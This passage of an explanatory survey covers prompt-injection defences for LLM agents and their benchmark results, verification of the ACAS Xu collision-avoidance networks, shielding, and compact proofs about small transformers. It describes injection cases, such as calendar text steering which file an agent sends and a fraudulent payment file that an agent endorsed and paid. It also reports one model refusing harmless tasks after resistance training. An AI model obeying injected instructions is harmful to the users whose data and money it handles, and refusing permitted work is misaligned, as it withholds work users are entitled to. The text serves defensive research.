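The first three steps stop untrusted text from adding actions to the plan, but the text can still make the quarantined model return a wrong address or file name. The last two steps, which computer scientists call information-flow control, limit where such a value can go.

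Suppose a user writes, "Send the file named in my calendar to Ana." The planning model might produce this program:

```
event = read_calendar("tomorrow")
name  = quarantined_model("Which file does this name?", event)
file  = open_file(name)
send_email(to = contacts["Ana"], attachment = file)
```

If a stranger wrote the calendar entry, it may contain its own instructions. These instructions cannot add a second email, because the program sends only one, and they cannot change the recipient, because Ana's address comes from the user's contacts. They could still make the quarantined model name the wrong file, such as a tax return. The interpreter then checks whether Ana may read that file and blocks the email if she may not read it.

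Ana could still receive the wrong file from among those she is allowed to see. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Text in the calendar can change the email's content in any way, but not its recipient.

For a request like "Do whatever this email asks", the planning model can't choose the right actions, because they depend on the email, which it must not read. The system can refuse the request or show the user every action for approval, although people who have to approve many actions tend to start approving all of them.

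The planning model can also weaken the separation by writing a program with a branch for every tool and letting the quarantined model choose among them. The separation formally holds because every action is in the plan, but the sender of an email that the quarantined model reads can control which tools run. CaMeL's planning model wrote such a program in two test runs with the policy checks switched off, and the attacks succeeded.

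### Noninterference

The property that information-flow control aims for is called noninterference. Suppose an agent A has trusted inputs t, such as the user's request, and untrusted inputs u, such as incoming email. Noninterference requires that, for every t and every pair u and u′,

> trusted outputs of A(t, u) = trusted outputs of A(t, u′)

People who control only the untrusted inputs can therefore change only outputs that the system labels untrusted. In the calendar example, the attachment is labeled untrusted and the recipient is labeled trusted. A policy can allow untrusted attachments but require trusted recipients.

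The same definition also covers secrecy. If t stands for the public inputs and u for the secret ones, changing a secret input must not change any public output.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a theorem about agents has to compare probabilities. It also has to allow for runs that the interpreter blocks, since a blocked run can itself reveal something. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a theorem that allows a secret to affect whether a run finishes but nothing else. This limits leakage. If the agent fails to finish 2% of the time with either of two secrets, the probability of any public result can differ between them by at most two percentage points.

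Full noninterference would rule out some useful agents. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an assistant that answers meeting requests with the times its user is free. Noninterference forbids this because the replies depend on a private calendar, even though the user wants them to.

Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary one that runs the same plan and never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing that the imaginary one wouldn't. Machine-checked proofs show that the agent meets this definition if, as soon as it first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool that an injected instruction could use. The theorem assumes, among other things, that each injected instruction causes a single tool call.

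An agent restricted in this way cannot answer an email after reading it. This is not a loss under the definition, because the imaginary agent has the same restrictions. As Dongol points out, software that blocked every action would satisfy the definition, so developers have to measure usefulness separately.

### What CaMeL loses on AgentDojo

Most tests of these defences use AgentDojo, a simulated office, bank, chat service and travel agency with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacked cases. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. In later tests, other researchers found a much larger loss.

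In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies on, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and compared it with other defences. The figures are percentages.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 59.8 | 47.0 |
| Repeating the user's request after untrusted text | 87.6 | 63.7 | 44.6 |
| Marking untrusted text as data | 81.7 | 54.2 | 49.2 |
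| Classifier that detects injected instructions | 40.1 | 24.0 | 9.5 |
| Progent (tool rules that a model writes for each task) | 78.2 | 57.6 | 11.5 |
| CaMeL | 38.0 | 40.7 | 0.2 |
| KAIROS | 85.1 | 69.5 | 2.7 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result from an adapted version of CaMeL, which completed 29 of the 97 tasks and resisted all 629 attacks. The models and the test set-up may account for some of the difference from the original figures. In the tests by Hempel and colleagues, for instance, no user was available to approve blocked actions, so tasks that needed approval failed.

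CaMeL can fail a task because its planning model must write a program before it has seen any data, or because the policy forbids a step the task needs. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the first kind of failure in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* by running CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a test of multi-step professional tasks. Completion fell by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Better models seem to need less trial and error to write a working program. They may not help much with the second kind of failure, because the policy forbids the same steps however capable the planner is.

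Hempel and colleagues' KAIROS system runs the agent inside a virtual machine and checks everything that leaves it. KAIROS releases an action if the values that control it, such as a recipient's address, come from trusted sources and the data is allowed to go to that destination. It holds doubtful actions until a second language model approves or refuses them, while the agent keeps working. When the researchers had KAIROS refuse all doubtful actions instead, it completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks, about the same as CaMeL.

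KAIROS can serve as the tested system in the middle of the price formula from the first section. It completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent, so the formula would attribute the whole loss of about 45 points to the guarantee. That probably overstates the guarantee's effect, because KAIROS does not fully have the guaranteed property. Some attacks succeeded, and the success rate rose to 8.8% in a separate test against an attacker who kept rewriting the injected text.

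KAIROS does offer a weaker guarantee. If its isolation and checking software work correctly, no action takes effect outside the virtual machine until that software releases it. Whether the software releases the right actions depends partly on the second model's judgement.

### The LLMbda calculus

CaMeL's developers designed it to be secure but did not prove a theorem about its security. Garby and colleagues found two gaps in how it tracks secrets. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it. If the secret causes the program to skip that step, the variable stays public, even though someone could learn about the secret from the unchanged value. The second gap is that the software that retries failed programs runs outside the tracking. One blocked attempt reveals at most one yes-or-no fact, but unlimited retries could reveal an entire secret.

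To close such gaps, the researchers designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value has a label, and every rule of the language specifies how labels combine. They proved noninterference for all programs in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running, and checked the proofs with the proof checker Lean. The proofs also cover the interpreter that runs the agent and calls the model. They hold whatever the model writes, even if an attacker controls the model.

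LLMbda has a command called "endorse", which relabels an untrusted value as trusted. A program that uses it gives up some protection against untrusted data, but a reviewer can find the command in the code. A second theorem guarantees that endorsing a value can't expose a secret.

The researchers' test agent, Randori, tests its program on an artificial copy of the tools and runs it on real data only once it works. Error messages from real data therefore never reach the planning model. The researchers ran Randori three times on each of the 16 tasks in AgentDojo's banking section. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 48, without attacks.

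| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 | 31 |
| Randori without endorsement | not tested | 26 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 | 34 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 | 18 |

Switching on the policy checks roughly halved CaMeL's score with both models. Randori, whose checks were always on, scored about the same as CaMeL with its checks off. With only 16 different tasks, the margins of error are about 20 points or more either way, too wide to tell whether Randori or CaMeL without checks is better. The halving is easier to believe because it fits the results on all 97 tasks. Garby and colleagues also cite TypeGuard, a similar system written in Haskell, whose score on 21 chat-service tasks fell from 15 to 8 when its policies were switched on.

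Part of Randori's advantage comes from endorsement, which lets untrusted values become trusted. Three of the 16 tasks require the agent to read a file and act on its contents, which is impossible without endorsement. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so the comparison does not show that a proof makes an agent more useful.

### How attacks can succeed despite a theorem

Randori resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. Both failures involved the same task and the same attack, with GPT-5.2 as the model. The user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, but an attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent payment request, which the agent endorsed and paid.

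This is consistent with the theorem, because endorsement is an explicit exception to the protection against untrusted data. The user had let the file determine a payment, and the labels record where a value came from, not whether it is genuine. Without endorsement, the agent blocks the fraudulent payment but would also block a genuine one. The theorem still guaranteed that the attacker could not use the endorsement to extract secrets.

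A scoring rule can also count an attack as successful when nothing went wrong. Debenedetti and colleagues recorded two successful attacks in their own evaluation of CaMeL. One was the same payment case, which they had placed outside their threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word as part of its task, and AgentDojo's text-matching rule counted the quotation as a successful attack.

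The total of 1,296 runs also makes the test look harder than it was. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack into two groups. In 97 of them, the attack needs an action that no sensible plan for the task would include, and separating planning from reading is generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, a normal plan could carry out the attack. Information-flow control matters mainly for these 47, which made up 423 of the runs.

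### Tasks in which the data must decide the action

Many useful requests are milder versions of "do whatever this email asks". A programmer may ask an agent to install a project by following its instructions file, or to book a hotel only if the forecast is good. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 defences and concluded that 34 could not handle such tasks on their own, although a few could with a person's help. The survey lists five things that data may have to determine: which tool to use, what value to give it, which branch of a condition to follow, the result of a calculation, and what the user has authorised the agent to do.

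The survey's count seems harsh on some systems. It includes CaMeL among the 34, although CaMeL's programs can contain conditions and take values from untrusted text, as in the calendar example. However, the text can't add an action that the planning model did not include in the program, and CaMeL's policies may block values that the task needs.

Common tests may also make such defences look more useful than they are. Wang and colleagues found that all five benchmarks they reviewed specify the task almost entirely in the user's request. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent has to keep planning as it learns more. According to Hempel and colleagues' comparison, an undefended agent completed 55.5% of these tasks while under attack, compared with 0.6% for an agent protected by a detector and 5.8% for one using Progent. CaMeL was left out because it fixes its program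 before the task begins.

Agents can still do some of these tasks if developers limit how much influence untrusted text has on their actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that finds invoices and emails them to an accountant. A separate model reads each file and can answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can at most be misclassified as an invoice, and an attacker could achieve the same result by sending a fake invoice.

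LLMbda programs can apply the same idea to endorsement. If the quarantined model has to choose one of eight fixed categories for an email, the attacker controls at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of what the agent treats as trusted. This works when the developer can list the acceptable answers in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model, so they recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

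### Trained resistance and detectors

AI companies can also train a model to ignore instructions in the data it reads, and the model can still plan as it goes. Some recent models resist standard attacks well. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and tested five models without CaMeL on 949 attacked cases each. Attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases with GPT-4.1 and 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5.

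By the rule of three, no successes in 949 cases suggests a success rate below about 0.3% for attacks of the same kind. This result is weak evidence about attackers who study a model and adjust their text. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that, in larger tests, such attackers have succeeded against every frontier model tried. Training can also make a model too cautious. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in this test, possibly because it associated the well-known test environment with attacks.

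Resistance to prompt injection can also weaken when the tasks change. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist them, succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% of the time on AgentDyn.

Detectors have similar limits. The one that Hempel and colleagues tested missed 9.5% of the attacks on AgentDojo and, in a separate test, 15.4% of those by the attacker who kept rewriting the text. It also removed so much harmless material that the agent completed fewer than half of its ordinary tasks. CaMeL reduced task completion by roughly as much, but with a far lower rate of successful attacks.

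Willison argues that a defence that stops 99% of attacks is still inadequate, because attackers look for the 1% that work. If each attempt independently had a 1.5% chance of working, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 46 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and a company might notice and block the attacker first. But an attacker who finds a text that works can send it to many users.

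### Gaps in the guaranteed designs

Designs that separate planning from reading also leave gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three: CaMeL trusts the user's first request, which may contain text copied from elsewhere; an attacker can still distort what the agent tells the user; and information can escape through side channels. Someone also has to write and update the policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says even he finds such policies hard to think through.

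A guarantee for one agent may not hold for a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which CaMeL protected every member. One agent took untrusted text from a database and put it into a request to another. The second agent treated the request as coming from its user. Its planning model therefore read the untrusted text directly and followed the instructions in it, even though each agent had kept to its own rules.

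They proved that this can happen in any such team if one of its tools returns untrusted data and the agents can freely pass results to each other. Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents separately and prevent the receiving planner from reading the data. In their tests, this reduced the average rate of successful attacks from 0.2% to zero. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

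## Learned aircraft controllers: verified networks and verified fallbacks

The guarantees for agents hold without any proof about the language model. Engineers can similarly let an unverified neural network steer a physical machine and add a verified monitor and a verified backup controller. If the network is small enough, they can also try to prove that the network itself behaves well. Researchers have tried such proofs most often on a system that steers drones away from other aircraft.

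### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it takes the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft and picks one of five instructions: carry on ("clear of conflict"), turn weakly left or right (1.5 degrees per second), or turn strongly left or right (3 degrees per second). The designers calculated the best instruction for a huge number of situations in advance and stored the answers in a table of over 2 gigabytes. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), that is too large for older aircraft electronics.

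Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous instruction (five options) and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude (nine options). Each has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. The networks seem to have matched the table's quality, and they sometimes did better because they fill in the gaps between its entries.

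An unexpected instruction could also go undetected in those gaps. Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out such an instruction.

### How Reluplex proves a property

With 300 neurons that can each be on or off, a naive verifier might have to check 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex postpones deciding whether most neurons are on or off. It searches for an input that would break the property, and treats the values before and after each ReLU as two separate variables that may temporarily violate the ReLU rule. It then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after it has had to repair the same neuron five times. Each split also narrows the possible values of other neurons, so splitting on about a tenth of them was often enough to settle the rest. If every case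 ends in a contradiction, no input breaks the property, so the property holds.

One property requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved it for all 42 networks tested, in a total of 7.8 hours. Each network scores five possible instructions and outputs the one with the lowest score. Another property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the intruder is far away and much slower than the drone. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four.

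Some properties turned out to be false. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which one network was inconsistent with the table, and the researchers planned to retrain it. Another property, that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow, failed for 35 networks. The researchers judged this property too strict, because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous instruction and this was acceptable.

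The proof did not make the networks less accurate, because nobody had trained them with the proof in mind. It took computing time and was possible only because the networks were already small.

### Larger networks

Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. The annual verification competition includes ten ACAS Xu properties, which make 186 problems across the networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186, either proving the property or finding a counterexample within a limit of about two minutes per problem. Reluplex had timed out when checking that one network never orders a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. That property appears to be false, and the three tools found counterexamples in under two seconds.

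The table gives solve rates for networks of several sizes.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Solved by the best tool | Solved by the second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100% | 61.5% |
| Residual networks (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| Residual network (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 89.0% | 88.5% |
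| VGG16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | 100% | 88.9% |

These rates depend on the choice of problems as well as on the networks. For the CIFAR-100 networks, the test's organisers left out pictures that a basic method could already verify, but the 18 problems for VGG16 include some in which only one pixel may change. Changing one pixel probably leaves few neurons undecided, so a verifier can handle a very large network. An ACAS Xu property covers a large region of possible encounters, which is a much stronger statement and has so far required a much smaller network.

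ACT's perfect score on the vision transformers also needs caution, because the people who set those problems had removed nearly all cases with a counterexample. A faulty tool that approved everything would have scored 100% too, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. The transformers also have only two or three layers and label about 60% of pictures correctly.

Verifiers can fail even on networks from certified training. The competition included six such image classifiers. Before the competition, the leading verifier had spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 problems about them and failed to settle 5%. VGG16, the largest network in the table, is about a seventh the size of VaultGemma.

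### Rounding errors

Most verifiers ignore the rounding errors of the computer that runs the network. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* how to find inputs for which these errors matter. They took a picture that an exact verifier had certified as robust, meaning that no allowed alteration could change its label in exact arithmetic, and dimmed it until it only just passed. They then used the verifier to find the allowed alteration that came closest to changing the label, and randomly adjusted the brightness values of that altered picture by at most 0.0000002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the network ran on the adjusted pictures, rounding errors sometimes changed the label.

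They found such pictures for five common ways of computing the same network. They started from artificially dimmed pictures, which leaves open whether ordinary pictures are affected. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) then reported failures found by starting from unaltered test pictures and staying within the certified radius.

These experiments used image classifiers. In ACAS Xu, rounding could change the instruction only where two scores are almost equal, which would seldom happen in a random encounter. An engineer can allow for this by proving a bound on the rounding error and proving that the forbidden instruction always loses by more than that bound. Reluplex did not do this, and its own calculations used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues say that their checks on the accumulated error do not guarantee soundness. By a strict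 definition, the original ACAS Xu results therefore fall slightly short of formal guarantees.

Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one such answer, and Vibecheck, which came second, gave none. Two researchers had built Vibecheck in two months, with Claude writing the code. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, as proof assistants already do for software.

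### One decision and a whole encounter

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) points out that a safety proof has to include how the aircraft move over time. A proof that the network orders a turn when an intruder is straight ahead doesn't show whether the turn is early enough or what the network will order a second later.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted a proof for whole encounters. They simplified the task as far as they reasonably could, assuming perfect sensors, a drone that obeys instantly and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They also rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a program can run the network on each one instead of reasoning about its neurons.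 The method works for networks of any size or design that have few inputs, and it avoids the mismatch between exact and rounded arithmetic inside the network.

The program worked backwards from every possible near-collision, defined as two aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. For each one, it calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and checked whether the network would then have given the instruction that led there. It repeated this until no earlier positions remained or the aircraft were more than 10 nautical miles apart, beyond the system's range. If the aircraft were that far apart, the program had found a route from a normal start to a near-collision.

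It usually found one in less than a minute. The original networks, without the grid, failed in the same situations. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the network turned the drone back into the path.

Random simulation was much worse at finding these cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced an average of about 17 near-collisions. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million would have contained none.

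Bak and Tran got a proof after limiting the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The program checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. But those speeds are about 680 to 820 miles per hour, faster than airliners normally cruise, and the system was meant to work from 100 feet per second upwards. They found another near-collision at 964 feet per second. The guarantee therefore excludes most of the flights where it would be useful. It also covers only the version with the grid, which Bak and Tran say usually performs slightly worse than the original.

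### The Simplex architecture and shielding

The alternative to verifying the network is to let it control the aircraft while that is safe, and to switch to a backup before it becomes unsafe. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. It combines an unverified advanced controller, a simple backup controller that has been proved safe, and a switch between them. The computer scientist Lui Sha described it in 2001 with the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight computers could fall back on simpler control rules from the older 747.

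Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how a program can construct the switch and the backup actions automatically for an agent that learns by trial and error. They call the result a shield. The construction has three steps:

1. Engineers write a model that lists, for every state and action, everything that might happen next. The model may include events that never occur in reality, but it must not leave out any that do.
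2. A program computes the set of recoverable states. It starts with every state that is not already a failure, and removes any state in which every available action might lead outside the set. Removing one state can make others unrecoverable, so the program repeats this until nothing changes.
3. While the machine is running, the shield checks each action that the agent proposes. If every outcome in the model stays inside the set, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the shield substitutes one that does stay inside.

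Every state in the set has at least one action that is certain to keep the machine in the set, so a machine that starts there never leaves, whatever the network proposes. In a Simplex system, the engineers choose the backup controller first, and a state counts as recoverable only if that controller can keep the machine safe from there.

The program does not analyze the network's internals, so the network's size doesn't matter, but the proof is only as reliable as the model of the environment.

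Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that their shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could then force a failure. Any unnecessary interference therefore comes from the model including behaviour that cannot occur in reality. In their example, a tank holds 100 litres and its inlet valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds. The model allows an inflow of up to 2 litres per second and an outflow of zero, so the level could rise by 6 litres, and the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. If the inflow were always 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 96 litres would be just as safe.

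### A braking example

Suppose a driverless cart travels through a tunnel and can see 30 metres ahead. A neural network sets its speed, and the backup controller does nothing except brake as hard as possible. The switch checks the situation every half second, and the cart keeps a constant speed between checks. If the cart moves at speed v and its brakes slow it by b metres per second every second, it can stop in time when

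> 0.5v + v²/(2b) ≤ distance to the obstacle

The first term is the distance the cart may cover before the next check, and the second is its braking distance.

On a dry floor, the brakes achieve b = 5. At 10 metres per second the cart needs 5 + 10 = 15 metres, so the switch need not act until an obstacle is 15 metres away. If the engineers are unsure about the floor, they may assume b = 2, which is realistic only on a wet floor. The cart then needs 5 + 25 = 30 metres, so the switch acts twice as far from the obstacle. If the floor is in fact dry, the cart stops about 20 metres short of the obstacle.

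The cautious model also lowers the cart's top speed, since an obstacle could appear at the edge of its view. With b = 5 the highest safe speed is 15 metres per second, and with b = 2 it is 10. A 3-kilometre trip then takes 300 seconds instead of 200.

If the network would have chosen 20 metres per second without a guard, the formula from the first section splits the lost speed into two parts. The property itself requires slowing from 20 to 15 to avoid collisions on a dry floor. The further drop from 15 to 10 is needed because the proof also has to cover a wet floor. A sensor that measured the floor's grip would recover most of the second part without weakening the guarantee.

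Too little caution is worse. If the engineers assume b = 5 and the floor is wet, a cart travelling at 15 metres per second may cover 7.5 metres before the switch acts, leaving 22.5 metres to brake. It hits the obstacle at about 11.6 metres per second, even though the proof contains no error, because the proof assumed a floor with more grip.

### Performance with and without a shield

A shield can also improve performance. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared agents trained with and without shields in two small grid worlds, one where the agent had to reach a goal across slippery ground beside lava and one where it had to avoid an adversary. The experiments used several shields with different risk thresholds and averaged five training runs for each setting. In the second world, a shield built for the worst possible adversary helped the agent, which could concentrate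 on its task instead of learning by trial and error how to escape. In the earlier experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, agents with a shield also did at least as well as those without.

These results are encouraging for training, but they probably understate the loss on real machines. An agent that falls into lava earns nothing more in that attempt, so a guard that prevents the fall raises its score. A guard on the cart would slow most of its trips to prevent an occasional crash. The grid worlds also have an unusually accurate model, because the software generates it from the program that runs the world, so there is nothing like the uncertainty about the tunnel floor.

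A shield that models other aircraft realistically might permit a drone hardly any flights. Bak and Tran note that no avoidance system can be safe against an intruder that is faster than the drone and steers towards it. If the model allows such an intruder, very few encounters are recoverable, and the shield would have to keep the drone on the ground or far from other traffic. The drone can operate if the model assumes that intruders fly straight, but the guarantee then doesn't cover an intruder that turns. Anyone designing a similar shield for a general AI system faces the same choice, but would have to model far more kinds of behaviour.

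## Proving what a small transformer does

A shield can keep a machine safe without anyone analysing the neural network it guards. But some properties of a language model, such as whether it will behave well on inputs nobody has tried, depend on what the network has learned. A few researchers have tried to prove statements about the learned behaviour of transformers, the kind of network that language models use. Even with tiny transformers and easy tasks, they had to choose between a very long proof and a weak result.

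### Picking the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained transformers to pick the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, so the right answer for [12, 49, 50, 7] is 50. Each model had a single attention layer and none of the other layers found in a full language model. The researchers trained 151 models from different random starting points (seeds) so that their results would not depend on one lucky network. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

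The researchers wanted to prove that a model's accuracy over all possible lists is at least some number b. That claim covers every input the model could receive, whereas a robustness certificate covers only small changes to one picture.

The simplest proof is to run the model on every list and count the right answers. With K = 4 there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists, and the check takes about 10¹⁴ operations. Each additional number multiplies the count of lists by 64. With K = 20 the check would take about 4 × 10⁴⁴ operations, or 10²¹ times as many as training GPT-3 took. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs.

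### What the model learned

Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs using mechanistic interpretability, which means working out a network's algorithm from its parameters. They found that the models solve the task in two steps.

First, the attention layer gives each number in the list a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is 1 smaller. In [12, 49, 50, 7], the 50 gets about 77% of the weight, the 49 gets about 23%, and the other two get almost nothing. Second, the layer copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so 50 gets the highest score.

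The order of the list barely affects the result, and neither does the "direct path", a connection that carries the last number to the output without going through the attention layer. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest number is that small in only about 0.01% of lists.

An interpretability researcher could stop there, but a proof has to set a limit on everything that "barely" matters.

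### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

The first shortcut works because attention takes a weighted average, so a mix of several wrong numbers can't do more harm than the most harmful of them would alone. Gross and colleagues used this to prove that a model gets a list right if it gets certain simpler lists right, each containing at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For [12, 31, 50, 7], these include [12, 12, 50, 7] and [31, 31, 50, 7]. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose the three numbers, and for each choice the program assumes the least favourable order.

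This "cubic" proof needs about 4 million times fewer operations than checking every list, and it proves an average accuracy of 95.3%. It leaves nearly 790,000 lists without a proof, although the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong.

To keep its work below the cube of the vocabulary size, the program can look at only two numbers at a time. It then has to consider parts of the calculation separately and assume the worst case for each, even if no single list could produce all those worst cases together. The best-known version in the paper's main comparison proves an accuracy of 70.2%.

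The proved accuracy depends heavily on how the program separates the parts. If two terms depend on the same number in the list, taking the minimum of each separately ignores the link between them, as interval bounds do with x − x. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the predictable part of one term into the other before taking the minimums. Without this trick, the proved accuracy falls from 70.2% to 34.9%, with almost no saving in computation.

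They tried 102 strategies: the full check, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the shorter kind. The table gives results for six of them, averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 1 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, attention simplified | 4 million | 67.5% |
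| Sub-cubic, direct path simplified, crude error bound | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The last two rows replace part of the model with a simpler approximation and set a limit on the error. This works fairly well for attention, because one pattern (larger numbers get more weight, whatever the last number is) is about 620 times as strong as the next. Neither strategy saves computation at this size, but the computation they need would grow more slowly for some parts of a larger model. The error limit in the last row is so loose that the proof covers only about 57 of the 16.8 million lists.

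The tightness of a bound depends on how well the explanation fits the model, as well as on the proof's length. Among proofs of the same length that rely on the single attention pattern, bounds tend to be tighter for models that follow the pattern more closely. The correlation is moderate even in the clearest case, where the pattern's strength accounts for about 41% of the variation in the bound.

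The advantage over checking every input becomes very large for longer lists, as the next table shows. The actual accuracies for K above 4 are estimates from sampling, because nobody could run the full check.

| K | Operations to check every list | Operations for the cubic proof | Actual accuracy | Cubic proof | Sub-cubic proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁷ | 99.92% | 95.3% | 70.2% |
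| 5 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10⁷ | 99.90% | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10⁸ | 99.88% | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 4 × 10⁴⁴ | 5 × 10⁸ | 99.5% | 88.4% | 56.1% |

As with the ACAS Xu networks, the proof did not make the models less accurate, because the researchers analysed them after ordinary training. The user does lose information, because the proof guarantees only 88.4% accuracy for a model that is right 99.5% of the time.

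Testing would give a much better figure here. For K = 4, a test on 10,000 random lists would typically find about eight errors, enough for 95% confidence that the accuracy is above 99.8%. A proof offers certainty instead of 95% confidence, but few people would accept a bound several points lower for that reason alone. The case for compact proofs is stronger when failures are too rare to show up in a sample, or when the goal is to check whether an explanation of a network is right.

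### Compounding errors

Gross and colleagues identify one main obstacle to shorter proofs. After they explain the main pattern in each part of a model, small leftovers remain that look like noise. These mostly cancel out in practice, but unless someone can show why, a proof has to allow for the worst combination.

Suppose each neuron in a layer adds up 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and an approximation puts each input off by 0.01. If the errors have random signs, most of them cancel, and the neuron's output is typically off by about 0.01 too. If the signs are unknown, the proof must allow for all 100 errors pushing the output the same way, which gives an error of 0.1. After four such layers, the typical error is still about 0.01, but the bound has grown to 100. Interval bounds for image classifiers grow with depth for much the same reason.

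The problem appeared even in the one-layer models, because their attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. When the researchers multiplied the matrices first and then simplified the product, the remaining error could shift one attention score relative to another by at most about 1.8. When they simplified each matrix first and combined the worst-case errors, the limit rose to about 97, and the accuracy bound became trivial. They could get the lower limit by multiplying the matrices out, but they had simplified them to avoid that work.

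The experiments show that unexplained errors can ruin a short proof about a very small transformer. The experiments didn't test large transformers, but errors will plausibly ruin short proofs about those too, because a language model has dozens of layers in which errors can build up. Gross and colleagues speculate that for many networks, no short explanation that people can understand will show why the errors cancel. They call it an open question whether their approach can scale, and argue that the main difficulty is understanding the networks, which interpretability researchers have to do anyway.

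AI's new ability to write long proofs may help less here than it has with ordinary software, because programmers give software a structure that a proof can follow. Researchers first have to discover a trained network's structure, and some of its behaviour may have no structure simpler than the network itself.

### Other tasks

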